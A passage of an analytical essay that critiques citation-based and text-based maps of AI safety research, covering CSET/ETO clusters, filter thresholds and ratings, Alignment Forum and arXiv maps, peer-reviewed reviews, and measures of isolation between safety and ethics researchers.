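In 2023, Toney and Probasco searched the rebuilt map, which still used only citations. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from the NIST framework, including "fairness", "privacy", "robustness", "safety" and "trust". They found 322,209 papers, or 14% of the AI papers in CSET's collection. Many were irrelevant, since a paper on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets also mentions safety. To reduce this problem, they kept only the 18 clusters in which at least 25% of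 papers contained one of the terms.

Toney and Probasco read the titles of the central papers in each cluster and judged all of them relevant. Unlike Toner and Acharya, they didn't estimate how many of the other papers were relevant. Their total of 29,858 articles in five years therefore includes an unknown number on other subjects. ETO's own five-year count of AI safety articles was roughly 30,000, but ETO offers this only as a very rough comparison, and the two totals could cover different papers.

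Four of the 18 clusters are new versions of clusters from the 2022 brief, covering adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors, testing and verification, and the larger of the interpretability clusters. The other four are missing, including all three on reward learning. None of the 13 NIST terms has much to do with how a system learns its goals, so the reward learning clusters are probably missing because of the search terms more than any decline in the research. The new version of the AI risk cluster is also missing. The 18 do include clusters on federated learning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias in language processing, watermarks for neural networks, and attacks on face and iris recognition.

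Toner and Acharya had rejected a cluster with no theme they could identify, in which only 15% of papers were about interpretability. After CSET added data and ran the clustering again, the closest match to that cluster was one of the 18, a newcomer with a clear topic. It covers explainable reinforcement learning, which helps people understand why a system trained by trial and error acts as it does.

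The percentages also changed over time as researchers changed their vocabulary. From around 2017, the share of papers containing one of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57% in the adversarial-examples cluster, from 24% to 45% in federated learning, and from 42% to 63% in the main interpretability cluster. A cluster could cross the 25% line because its authors started using the word "robustness", with no change in what they studied.

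### Whether adversarial examples drew work away from other problems

Toner and Acharya suggest that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. The timing of growth in their robustness clusters is consistent with this. The clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, when the first of the two papers that introduced adversarial examples appeared. They began to grow slowly in about 2015, then rapidly from around 2017.

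But the size of the cluster cannot show that it drew researchers away from other problems. Suppose that most of the new authors came from computer vision and would otherwise have kept working on more accurate image classifiers. Data poisoning and verification would then have lost nobody, and robustness as a whole would have gained a great deal. If the new authors would otherwise have worked on verification, the cluster would be the same size. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the authors would have done instead, which a count of papers doesn't record.

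The count also doesn't show that prestige attracted researchers to these topics. Adversarial examples may simply be convenient to study, since a researcher can start with an existing classifier and a standard set of images. Researchers in the European Union published almost as much as those in the United States in the interpretability clusters, which Toner and Acharya think may be due to the EU's 2016 privacy law and the prospect of a legal right to an explanation. In a later summary of the brief, Acharya leaves open whether a few founding papers or events such as the Asilomar conference on AI drove the growth of safety research.

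The search terms also favoured adversarial examples, because "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" are phrases specific to that topic. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift", the usual name for what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data, because the phrase appears in many areas of machine learning. The search therefore had no direct way to find work on distributional shift, which is the kind of related problem that might be neglected.

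Toney and Probasco's results suggest that such work would be hard to find in any case. For each of their terms, they counted the clusters with at least one AI paper that used it. "Reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters, "safety" in 9,120 and "robustness" in 8,758, compared with 958 for "fairness". They infer that researchers all over AI treat reliability, safety and robustness as qualities a system should have, whereas fairness is more of a subject in its own right. Many of those papers may only mention the word. Still, if papers on reliability are each grouped with the application they concern, the map has no reliability cluster to compare with the one on adversarial examples.

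An older study, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), gives the suggestion some support. Juric and colleagues counted papers by topic without making a map, using searches adjusted until about 90% of the results were relevant. They did search for distributional shift, and describe it as only starting to emerge, while work on adversarial robustness was growing strongly. But searches that strict miss papers that describe the problem in other words. The study also found that interpretability contributed most to the growth of safety research, so adversarial examples were not clearly the main focus by every measure.

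The clusters support the narrower claim that most of the robustness papers Toner and Acharya could find were about adversarial examples. That is a good reason to ask robustness researchers whether other problems need more work.

### Existential risk and trust in AI

None of the maps above uses co-citation. A web search for a co-citation map of AI safety, AI alignment or existential risk found none, though one may well exist. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) collected 608 papers that use the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI", but its maps link authors who wrote together and keywords that appear together.

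The nearest citation map of existential risk is in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), by Jehn, Engler and colleagues. They used bibliographic coupling, which links documents that share references, and gave a shared reference less weight the more documents cite it. They started with 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". After they removed documents with almost no links to the rest and clusters about other subjects, such as existential risk in the context of an illness, 1,105 documents in ten clusters remained.

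AI has the most papers of any topic on this map, with climate change a close second. The AI cluster shares many references with the cluster of founding texts on existential risk. Jehn and colleagues think this is because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in advanced AI. The AI cluster, like CSET's cluster on AI risk, mixes papers on the ethics of digital minds, competition between AI developers and the social effects of present-day systems. The map can't show whether this literature is cut off from machine learning, because the collection excluded technical papers that never mention either phrase.

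Nuclear war has no cluster on this map, although researchers have studied it for about as long as climate change. A citation map can miss established subjects such as nuclear war and invasive biology.

Trust in AI is the subject closest to AI safety that has a true co-citation map. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, screened 15,144 records and kept 1,156 studies that measured how much people trust AI systems. These studies cite 36,306 works, and the map links two of them when the same study cites both.

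The cited works form three main clusters. Eight of the ten works that the studies cite most often are in one cluster, and the other two are in a second. The third contains more recent work, including the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's individual predictions. Benk and colleagues didn't name these clusters, but their map of the journals and conferences in which the cited works appeared is easier to interpret. It has one group for human factors and ergonomics, another for management, technology and economics, and a third for computer science.

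Research on trust in AI draws on three separate literatures, and its oldest ideas come from outside AI. About 58% of the studies come from technical fields such as computer science and robotics, yet most of the ten leading works come from human factors research. A 2004 paper by Lee and See on trust in automation such as autopilots is cited in 26% of the studies and helps to connect the clusters. Co-citation usually lags behind new research, so none of the ten is more recent than 2015, even though the number of studies rose steeply in 2021.

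The study covers how people respond to AI systems and excludes research on making the systems safer. But the LIME paper is also the one that papers in Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters cite most, so the psychologists who measure trust and the engineers who try to explain models share at least one influential source. A co-citation map of AI safety could show whether any paper similarly links general writing on AI risk to technical safety research, or whether hardly anyone cites the two together.

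## ETO's current map, which combines citations and text

In December 2025, ETO replaced its citation-only clusters with ones that also use the wording of titles and abstracts. The change was meant to avoid grouping unrelated papers, which ETO says could happen just because one cited another. The new map also links each paper to others on the same subject based on their text, which helps keep unrelated papers in separate clusters.

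ETO's new map can link two papers with similar text even if neither cites the other. ETO describes the clusters as groups of papers that cite one another *and* have similar text, but one definition in its documentation uses "or", which fits the procedure better. The new map is less useful for judging whether groups of researchers are isolated from one another, because shared vocabulary alone can put their papers in the same cluster.

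### From 280 million publications to 91,000 clusters

The July 2026 documentation from ETO describes the procedure, which has seven main steps:

1. ETO merges the records of several databases, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and removes duplicates. This leaves over 280 million publications.
2. A multilingual language model turns titles and abstracts into embeddings. ETO links publications with similar embeddings and combines these links with the citation links in a single network.
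3. ETO sets aside papers that are too new or have too few recorded references and citations.
4. It runs the Leiden algorithm several times and discards unstable links, which are links between papers that often end up in different clusters.
5. It runs Leiden again on the papers and links that remain.
6. It dissolves every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moves each of those papers to the remaining cluster with which it has the strongest connection.
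7. It adds the papers from step 3, again by strongest connection.

In its earlier documentation, ETO gives the test for step 4. It runs the algorithm five times and discards a citation link if the two papers share a cluster in fewer than three runs. Suppose a paper on safe robot learning is grouped with safety papers in three runs and with robotics papers in two. ETO keeps its citation links to the safety papers and discards those to the robotics papers, so its ties to robotics are much weaker in the final run than they really are.

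On average, fewer than 1% of papers now switch clusters from one run to the next. This makes the map consistent, but the actual boundaries between topics are no sharper. Papers that connect two topics are the most likely to lose links.

ETO's documentation doesn't give the weight of text links relative to citation links, so a user can't tell whether a cluster mainly reflects citations or similar wording. ETO also reports that 51% of the articles in its collection have no abstract, which leaves only a title to compare.

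### Papers less than 1,000 days old

Under the rule in step 3, a paper can help to form clusters only if it meets one of two conditions:

- ETO's data show that it cites at least ten other papers, and it is more than four years old.
- It cites at least one paper, at least one paper cites it, and it is more than 1,000 days old.

Four years is longer than 1,000 days, so no paper younger than 1,000 days qualifies. Counting back 1,000 days from December 2025 gives a cutoff of about March 2023. If ETO applied the rule as written, a safety topic that arose after that date could not have formed its own cluster. ETO doesn't mention this consequence, which is inferred from the rule.

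Many slightly older topics would be missing too. Step 6 drops clusters with fewer than 50 papers, and newer papers rejoin only in step 7. A topic with 30 eligible papers at the cutoff and 3,000 since would therefore have no cluster of its own.

AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Research on it largely began with the paper "AI Control" in December 2023. Under the rule, papers on the subject would all be in clusters that formed around older work, perhaps including "Security and Safety of Language Models". The map would have no dot labelled "AI control", no matter how many papers on the subject there were. The clusters containing them would look larger and faster-growing than the older topics they were named after.

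The earlier documentation has the same rule but dates the last clustering to "fall summer 2025", apparently an unfinished correction. That date would put the cutoff between September 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a cutoff at the start of that range would exclude all the research that followed its release, while one at the end would include the first few months.

The 2021 version of the map had no minimum age for papers. Rahkovsky and colleagues required only one reference and one citation, so a paper a few months old could help form a cluster if someone had already cited it. A minimum age makes sense for a map made only from citations, because young papers have few, but it makes less sense for a map that also uses text.

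The rule's wording may come from an earlier version of the map, and ETO may no longer apply it as written. The definition of an unstable link also looks like a leftover, since it mentions only citations. A cluster with fewer than 50 papers from before the cutoff would show that the rule doesn't work as described.

According to its earlier documentation, ETO puts each paper that appears between clusterings in the cluster it cites most, and may move it later as it gains citations. The newer documentation mentions only "a similar method" to the one in step 6. If ETO still places new papers by citations alone, a paper with a single recorded reference joins that reference's cluster, and the newest papers could again have the mismatches that led ETO to add text.

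### How the map finds AI safety clusters

The map's AI safety filter depends on labels for individual papers. ETO counts a paper as AI safety if one program labels it as AI research and another labels it as safety research. To build the second program, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as relevant to safety or not. Other CSET researchers took part in a second reading of 256 papers, and the two readings agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, most of which look for particular words, venues or dates, and used them to train the program on a larger set of papers.

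In a test, the program found 79.8% of the safety papers, and 73.1% of the papers it labelled as safety were in fact about safety. Combined with the average score ETO gives for safety and non-safety papers, these figures imply that about 31% of the test papers were on safety and that the program wrongly labelled about 13% of the others as safety. The test was probably harder than normal use, since some of the papers came from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Across all AI research, the program labels only about 2% of papers as safety, so it must mislabel a much smaller share of non-safety papers there.

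By default, the filter shows clusters in which at least 10% of articles from the past five years have the safety label, but users can change the threshold. If the error rate from the test also held for a cluster on a subject close to safety, that cluster could reach 10% solely through articles wrongly labeled as safety research.

The threshold can distort estimates of the amount of safety research even when every label is correct. For example, a robot navigation cluster with 500 recent articles, 60 of them on safety (12%), would count as a safety cluster. Its dot on the map would represent all 500 articles, so anyone who estimated the amount of safety research by adding up the dots would count 440 articles too many. An image recognition cluster with 5,000 recent articles, 450 of them on safety (9%), would be filtered out, although it contains more than seven times as much safety research.

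A low threshold helps find scattered work, but a higher one is better for describing a field. For *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) chose AI clusters for a panel of experts to discuss, and required at least 50% of the papers in each cluster to be about AI. The same threshold for safety would remove both imaginary clusters and their 510 safety papers.

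### What the ratings measure

ETO gives each cluster several figures, which are easy to misread:

| Figure | How ETO calculates it | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Articles from the past five years | How many of them are about safety |
| Growth rating | Percentage of clusters that grew more slowly over the past three years | How many articles the cluster gained |
| Citation rating | Average citation percentile of articles from the past five years | Whether a few papers receive most of the citations |
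| Link between two clusters | Number of connections between their articles, by citation and by text | Which cluster cites the other |

The growth rating of 99.97 for "Security and Safety of Language Models" means only about 27 of the map's 91,000 clusters grew faster. A much smaller cluster could have the same rating after gaining far fewer papers.

To calculate a cluster's citation rating, ETO compares each article with all articles from the same year, in every field, and averages the resulting percentiles. A cluster with one paper in the 99th percentile and nine in the 20th has a rating of about 28, while a cluster of ten papers in the 60th percentile has a rating of 60. The rating therefore describes a typical paper in the cluster better than it describes the topic's total influence.

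ETO also predicts which clusters will have "extreme growth", which it defines as at least 8% a year for three years, or 26% in total. Its new forecasting program uses 141 features of each cluster and flags about 8% of clusters, compared with about 5% under the previous program. This increase may come entirely from the change of program, so it isn't evidence that more topics are growing quickly.

The link figure is the most relevant to isolation, but large clusters usually have higher counts because they have more papers to link to. On the 2021 map, Rahkovsky and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the number of links between two clusters by the first cluster's total links to all other clusters. For example, if 300 citations connect a safety cluster that has 1,000 outside links with a deep learning cluster that has 20,000, the strength of the tie is 0.3 measured from the safety cluster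 but only 0.015 measured from the deep learning cluster.

For each cluster, the current map also lists the clusters that cite it most and those it cites most. ETO bases both lists on citations alone. They are a better starting point for testing isolation than the combined link count because they separate incoming from outgoing citations.

### Safety-related clusters on the map

ETO names five of the eight large, fast-growing clusters that it found by searching for both AI and cybersecurity in spring 2026:

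| Cluster title | ID number | Articles in five years | Growth rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and Safety of Language Models | 28702 | At least 1,000 | 99.97 |
| Detection and Analysis of AI-Generated Text | 35124 | At least 1,000 | 99.77 |
| Privacy and Security in Federated Learning | 3388 | 5,020 | At least 90 |
| Federated Learning for Medical Data Privacy | 25455 | At least 1,000 | At least 90 |
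| Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning | 33683 | At least 1,000 | At least 90 |

The search didn't use the AI safety filter, so the list leaves out any safety cluster with little connection to cybersecurity. Some of the five listed clusters may not pass the filter, since ETO's definition of AI safety excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO's article gives the exact size of only one cluster and doesn't identify the nearest clusters to any of them. Current figures for the safety clusters as a group would have to come from the map itself.

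Staff check some of the machine-written titles and summaries by hand, but ETO warns that others may contain invented details. Even an accurate title mainly describes the cluster's central papers. The imaginary robot navigation cluster would probably have a title about navigation, so searching the titles for "safety" would miss it. Probasco and Schoeberl's experts had key phrases for each cluster but relied mostly on its list of central and highly cited papers to understand the subject. Using that list to check a machine-written title is sensible too.

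Older versions of the map show a wider range of safety research, but only as it stood at the time. In April 2024, ETO identified clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. Out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising data unlike a system's training data, is closely related to distributional shift, which Toner and Acharya had left out of their search terms. At least some work on distributional shift did form a cluster, so its absence from their results is poor evidence that researchers neglected the problem.

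ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* looked for clusters with at least 2,000 articles in five years and a growth rating of at least 90. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters met both conditions, and 21 of those were about AI. These AI clusters included ones on gender bias in language models, manipulating face recognition systems, and models that leak their training data. All three fall under the broad sense of AI safety, but none is mainly about the alignment of future systems. However, the search would have missed any fast-growing alignment cluster with fewer than 2,000 articles.

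### Comparing versions of the map

ETO's new clusters don't correspond one to one with these older ones, so nobody can trace the older clusters directly to the current map. The ID numbers don't help, because ETO assigns them arbitrarily. For example, cluster 5167 is about diagnosing plant diseases in *Red-hot topics in AI research*. In the brief by Probasco and Schoeberl, it is about neural radiance fields, a method for building three-dimensional scenes from images.

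The 2021 map had 126,915 clusters, and CSET (2023) put the number at over 85,000 after a later update. The current map has about 91,000. ETO changed its data and methods between versions, so differences in the total don't measure scientific change, such as topics disappearing and then coming back.

ETO adds papers to the map roughly every month but redraws the clusters only occasionally. If interpretability research split into two communities, any cluster they shared would remain a single topic on the map until the next full clustering. That run might produce two clusters, but the map would not record that they had once been one. The map also could not show two topics merging.

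The gaps in recent data also affect the growth rating, which is based on a three-year period that includes the two years ETO considers least complete. If every cluster were missing the same proportion of papers, the ranking would hardly change. But databases may pick up preprints sooner than journal articles, which would make AI clusters appear to grow faster than clusters in fields that rely on journals.

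Coverage of Chinese research has worsened because ETO no longer has access to many China-based journals. About 11.4 million of the 104.9 million papers in the 2021 clusters had Chinese titles, many of them from a Chinese database. A fall in China's share of a safety topic between the two maps could therefore come from the missing journals. The same problem affects comparisons within the current map. ETO found that only three of its eight AI and cybersecurity clusters had a Chinese organisation on at least 10% of their papers, but others might reach that level if the map included those journals.

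### The public dataset

In July 2026, ETO published the clusters as a dataset that anyone can download. It lists each cluster's publications, title, summary, size, keywords and leading authors. Researchers can use it to study the clusters without relying on the map's filters, and to check whether every cluster has at least 50 papers from before the March 2023 cutoff.

The published fields don't include a cluster's share of AI safety papers, its growth rating or its links to other clusters. Researchers can estimate growth from publication dates, and they may be able to work out the share of safety papers too. ETO separately publishes subject labels for individual papers in OpenAlex, one of the databases behind the map. A researcher could match the AI safety labels to the papers in each cluster and count safety papers across the whole map, including in clusters below the 10% threshold. The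 count would miss some non-English papers, because ETO has no labels for them, but it would show how much safety research is scattered among other subjects, which can't be determined from any of the published cluster lists.

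## Maps built from text alone

A map made from text alone can include any document, whether or not it cites anything. It can therefore cover the forum posts and company web pages that are often missing from citation databases and hard to place on citation maps.

The Alignment Forum is a curated site for AI alignment research. About half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called it their main platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*.

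### Forum posts and papers on one map

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which also appears as *Researching Alignment Research*, puts forum posts and papers on the same map. Its clusters are out of date because it came out before ChatGPT, but it is still a good example of what forum writing adds to a map and what problems it causes.

In March 2022, the team downloaded 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, leaving out event announcements. They also gathered 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, mostly from existing bibliographies and an alignment newsletter. Forum posts made up three-quarters of the material.

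The team collected many other texts, including 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites and 372 reports and papers that were not on arXiv, but left them off the map because their formats varied too much. A report that a laboratory published only on its company website would therefore be missing. The team thought these omissions were unlikely to bias the map strongly, since researchers often repost or announce such work on the forum.

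SPECTER, the model trained on which papers cite which, turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then grouped the texts with *k-means*. This method starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose five groups because adding more brought the texts only slightly closer to their central points, but they acknowledge the choice was partly subjective.

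| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Credited to its five most prolific authors | Published mostly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts for thinking about alignment | 988 | 444 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it | 670 | 165 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 75 | arXiv |
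| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 163 | arXiv |
| AI governance | Political, economic and ethical questions about advanced AI | 383 | 70 | Alignment Forum |

The clusters contain 3,201 texts in total, 356 more than the two sources supposedly provided, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The team chose the cluster names after looking at the leading authors and skimming the texts.

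Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. This is partly because the forum didn't let all users list co-authors until 2019.

Forum posts and papers also take very different amounts of work. Someone who posts each idea separately can produce dozens of texts in the time a team takes to finish one paper. Alignment foundations is the largest cluster, but its five most prolific authors wrote up to 45% of its texts, compared with at most 13% for tool alignment. These figures are upper limits because a text by two of the five counts twice. Adding forum posts improves a map's coverage but makes cluster size an even worse measure of effort.

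### The gap between foundations and applied research

In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues concluded that foundations research was insular and poorly integrated with applied work. They drew this conclusion because a few people wrote much of that research and it was far from the applied clusters on their two-dimensional map.

The distance is weak evidence. Flat maps usually distort distances, and the team acknowledges that differences in format between forum posts and papers also affect the embeddings. Most foundations texts are forum posts and most applied texts are papers, so the gap could partly reflect the difference between a post's opening paragraphs and a formal abstract. One way to check would be to measure how far apart the post and paper versions of the same work are on the map.

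The gap also shrank when the team added more papers. The number of arXiv papers in their original collection fell sharply after 2019, but only because the bibliographies were out of date. To find the missing papers, they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment papers cite. Given one of each at random, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence category (cs.AI) and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their cutoff. Some of these filled part of the space between foundations and agent alignment.

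The added papers may include many on other subjects, since a program that wrongly accepted only 4% of 50,000 unrelated papers would add 2,000. The team redrew the map with the new papers but didn't run k-means again, so the enlarged collection might not divide into the same five clusters.

### Later attempts to cover the field

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* draws on every arXiv paper on alignment and every Alignment Forum post, and organises about 800 links. The reviewers tried automatic clustering, but they say on the Shallow Review website that it "wasn't very good", and they used their own list of topics instead. They spent only about two hours on each entry, so their list is a quick guide and not a definitive classification.

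Other researchers have continued to make text maps. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, includes maps of separate collections of safety and ethics papers. The three projects below also use only papers, so they don't fill the gap in coverage of forum posts.

### A map of 112,313 arXiv papers

Moiri Gamboni's *AI Safety Landscape* aimed to replace a handmade 2017 map of safety research with one that a program could update. It was a project for a course on AI alignment, but its code is public and its description is unusually open about what went wrong.

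Gamboni downloaded the records of 712,724 computer science papers from arXiv and kept the 112,313 that listed cs.AI as a category. The first embedding model, ModernBERT, gave most pairs of papers similar scores, which made groups hard to separate. Gamboni switched to voyage-3-large because a related model had scored best on a public test of grouping arXiv papers by title and abstract. The new model represented each paper as 2,048 numbers. Gamboni reduced these to 37 with UMAP, then used HDBSCAN to find clusters.

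HDBSCAN found 153 clusters but left 49.57% of the papers, nearly 56,000, unclustered. Gamboni considered whether these papers might belong to new fields or connect several fields, but thought poorly chosen settings were a more likely cause. The best result came from a minimum cluster size of 96, close to the highest value tried, 100, so a higher minimum might have worked better. Because so many papers were left out, the clusters could greatly undercount the papers on a topic, and a safety topic with fewer than 96 papers could not form a cluster.

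Gamboni later called the decision to use only cs.AI a "major mistake", because many safety papers are in other categories. For example, the 2023 paper "AI Control" appears only in cs.LG, the machine learning category. Gamboni blamed the choice of category for the map's lack of clusters on existential risk and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification). Kirchner and colleagues had also searched only cs.AI for their extra papers, believing that most alignment papers on arXiv were there, so they would have missed any listed only in cs.LG.

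A language model then named each cluster and rated its relevance to AI safety from 0 to 1, based on the ten papers closest to the cluster's centre. It gave 0.95 to a cluster on jailbreaking (getting a language model to ignore its safety rules). But it also gave 0.80 to a cluster on diagnosing heart disease from electrical recordings, the same score as the main cluster on explainable AI. The need for diagnostic systems to be safe doesn't make diagnosis research part of AI safety, even in the broad sense. Adding up the high-scoring clusters would therefore greatly overstate the amount of safety research.

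### Peer-reviewed safety research and ordinary engineering

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) concludes that AI safety research is better understood as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, although many people assume it is mainly about existential risk.

They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords included three kinds of term:

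- a term for AI or machine learning
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system

This search, which ended in November 2023, found 2,666 papers. Following up 11 influential papers, some of them preprints, added another 117. The resulting set of 383 excludes papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use.

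Their map shows words, not papers. A program called VOSviewer linked two terms if they appeared in the same title or abstract, and sorted the terms into four clusters:

- human and social concerns, such as health, trust and accountability
- safe reinforcement learning, especially controlling a system under constraints
- supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, with an emphasis on noisy data and accuracy
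- adversarial attacks and defences

One paper can contribute words to all four clusters, so their sizes don't show how many papers there are on each subject.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared each cluster with an established kind of safety work. They likened the human concerns to safety in aviation and medicine, safe reinforcement learning to control theory, supervised learning to reliability engineering, and adversarial attacks to cybersecurity. They drew these comparisons themselves, as the algorithm had no papers on aircraft or power stations to compare with the AI papers. Counting how often the 383 papers cite safety engineering would be a more direct test of these links.

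Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection of papers also favoured their conclusion. Engineers and statisticians use "robust", one of the search terms, for methods that cope with bad data, so the search was likely to find work on that problem. Noise and outliers were the most common type of risk in the review. The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, included the papers on existential risk and on whether an AI system would accept correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all discussions on the Alignment Forum and a related site, LessWrong, where such questions are common.

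Kirchner and colleagues started with the Alignment Forum and alignment bibliographies, and their largest cluster was alignment foundations. None of the four clusters that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found in peer-reviewed databases was similar. Neither result shows how common each kind of work is across the field, because each team chose sources that favoured one kind.

The review shows that researchers have published a good deal of peer-reviewed work on the safety of present-day AI, which is enough to support Kasirzadeh's argument, in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, that a narrow focus on extinction overlooks engineers who are already fixing current systems. The review doesn't show that AI safety as a whole grew out of safety engineering, or that methods from aviation would work for the problems that forum writers discuss.

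### What people and algorithms each found in 497 alignment papers

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) studies alignment papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. *Sociotechnical* alignment concerns both how to produce a behaviour in an AI system and whether that behaviour is socially desirable. The paper's use of "alignment" includes bias and fairness, so it is close to the broad sense of AI safety.

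People made most of the decisions behind the study's figures, though an algorithm sorted the papers into topics:

| Result | How Dönmez and Falenska obtained it |
|---|---|
| 1,089 candidate papers | A keyword search of 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 |
| 790 papers left | BERTopic formed 20 clusters, and the researchers removed those on other subjects |
| 497 alignment papers | Three people read all 790 titles and abstracts |
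| 206 technical and 291 sociotechnical papers | The same people classified the 497 |
| 281 papers for detailed study | The researchers kept the sociotechnical papers that dealt with text |
| Ten topics | An algorithm sorted the 281 papers |
| Seven broader themes | The researchers combined some of the ten topics |

About 59% of the alignment papers were sociotechnical, but this share depends partly on the search terms. The seven keywords included "value", "moral" and "sociotechnical", which would favour papers on social questions. An alignment paper about a model's inner workings might contain none of the seven.

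The algorithm, *non-negative matrix factorisation*, starts with a table that has a row for each abstract and a column for each word. The numbers are high for words that are common in that abstract but rare in the others. The algorithm then looks for two smaller tables that, multiplied together, come as close as possible to the original:

abstracts × words ≈ (abstracts × topics) × (topics × words)

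One of the smaller tables gives the strength of each topic in each abstract, and the other gives the weight of each word in each topic. None of the numbers can be negative, so each abstract is a sum of topics. The user chooses the number of topics and can then assign each paper to its strongest topic.

The largest of the ten topics was bias and stereotyping, with 45 papers. Learning from human feedback had 39, preference data had 36, and jailbreaks and other safety problems had 32. The other topics included moral beliefs, personalisation and differences between cultures.

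The people who read the abstracts also labelled each paper's aim, and their most common label was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract didn't make the aim clear. The algorithm had no such label, and its ten topics account for all 281 papers. A map can therefore make a literature look more organised than it seems to someone reading it.

### Whether a topic forms one cluster or several

Interpretability, reward learning and attacks on AI systems look very different from one map to another. Toner and Acharya's citation map is included here for comparison:

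| Map | Number of clusters | Interpretability | Reward learning | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 8 on safety | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 5 | None of its own | Probably split between 2 | None of its own |
| Gamboni | 153 | At least 2 | None in the published top-20 lists | At least 6 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 4, of words | None of its own | None of its own | 1 |
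| Dönmez and Falenska | 10 | None of its own | 2 | 1 |

The number of clusters explains some of these differences. Kirchner and colleagues had only five, so they were unlikely to find one for interpretability. Gamboni's 153 clusters include separate ones for attacks on deep reinforcement learning, attacks on language processing systems and jailbreaking of large language models. Embeddings, at least from a recent model, can therefore distinguish similar attacks on different kinds of system. As a result, a text map, like a citation map, can scatter work on one safety problem among clusters for different systems.

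Gamboni's main interpretability cluster contains 2,262 papers, and a separate one on explainable reinforcement learning has 140. Toney and Probasco's citation map also has a separate cluster for the latter. The two maps were built from different papers and different kinds of link, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that explainable reinforcement learning is a distinct line of research. Dönmez and Falenska's map has no interpretability topic, mainly because they chose papers on social questions.

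Reward learning is harder to place in a single cluster. Kirchner and colleagues' value alignment cluster is about learning human preferences. But the leading authors in their agent alignment cluster include Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who wrote a well-known paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on learning goals from people. Work on reward learning was therefore probably in both clusters. In Dönmez and Falenska's study, the algorithm separated learning from human feedback from research on preference data, and the researchers combined the two into a theme with 75 papers.

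Reward learning has also become an ordinary part of AI development. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. *A genealogy of AI safety* uses the number of arXiv papers as a rough measure of work on RLHF, and reports that it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as RLHF became standard practice. Many of these papers may not mention safety, so a map of papers chosen by safety keywords would miss them. A map of all AI research could include them, but the people making it would still have to decide whether a paper that uses RLHF only to make a chatbot more helpful counts as safety research.

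## Links between authors and between fields, as evidence of isolation

The most detailed studies of whether AI safety research is isolated look at its boundary with AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that people can't challenge. The broad definition of AI safety includes much of AI ethics, so a gap between the two is a division within the field under that definition and a gap between related fields under the narrow one. There is much less evidence on whether safety research is cut off from mainstream machine learning.

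### How to measure a gap between two groups

In a hypothetical network of ten safety researchers and ten ethics researchers, everyone has written a paper with everyone else in their own group, which makes 90 links. One safety researcher has also written a paper with one ethics researcher, which brings the total to 91.

*Homophily* is the share of links that join members of the same group. In this example it is 90 out of 91, or 99%. To find the chance level, researchers keep the links as they are, shuffle the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the twenty people many times, and recalculate. After shuffling, about 47% of links join people with the same label on average. A second test keeps the labels and each person's number of links, but changes whom the links lead to.

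*Path length* is the smallest number of links needed to get from one person to another. Nobody in the example is more than three links from anyone else, so two groups can have very high homophily and still be only a few links apart. However, all 100 pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher depend on the same link. If either person who made that link left, no path between the groups would remain. Studies of isolation therefore also measure how much the connection between groups depends on a few people.

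### 6,442 conference papers on safety and ethics

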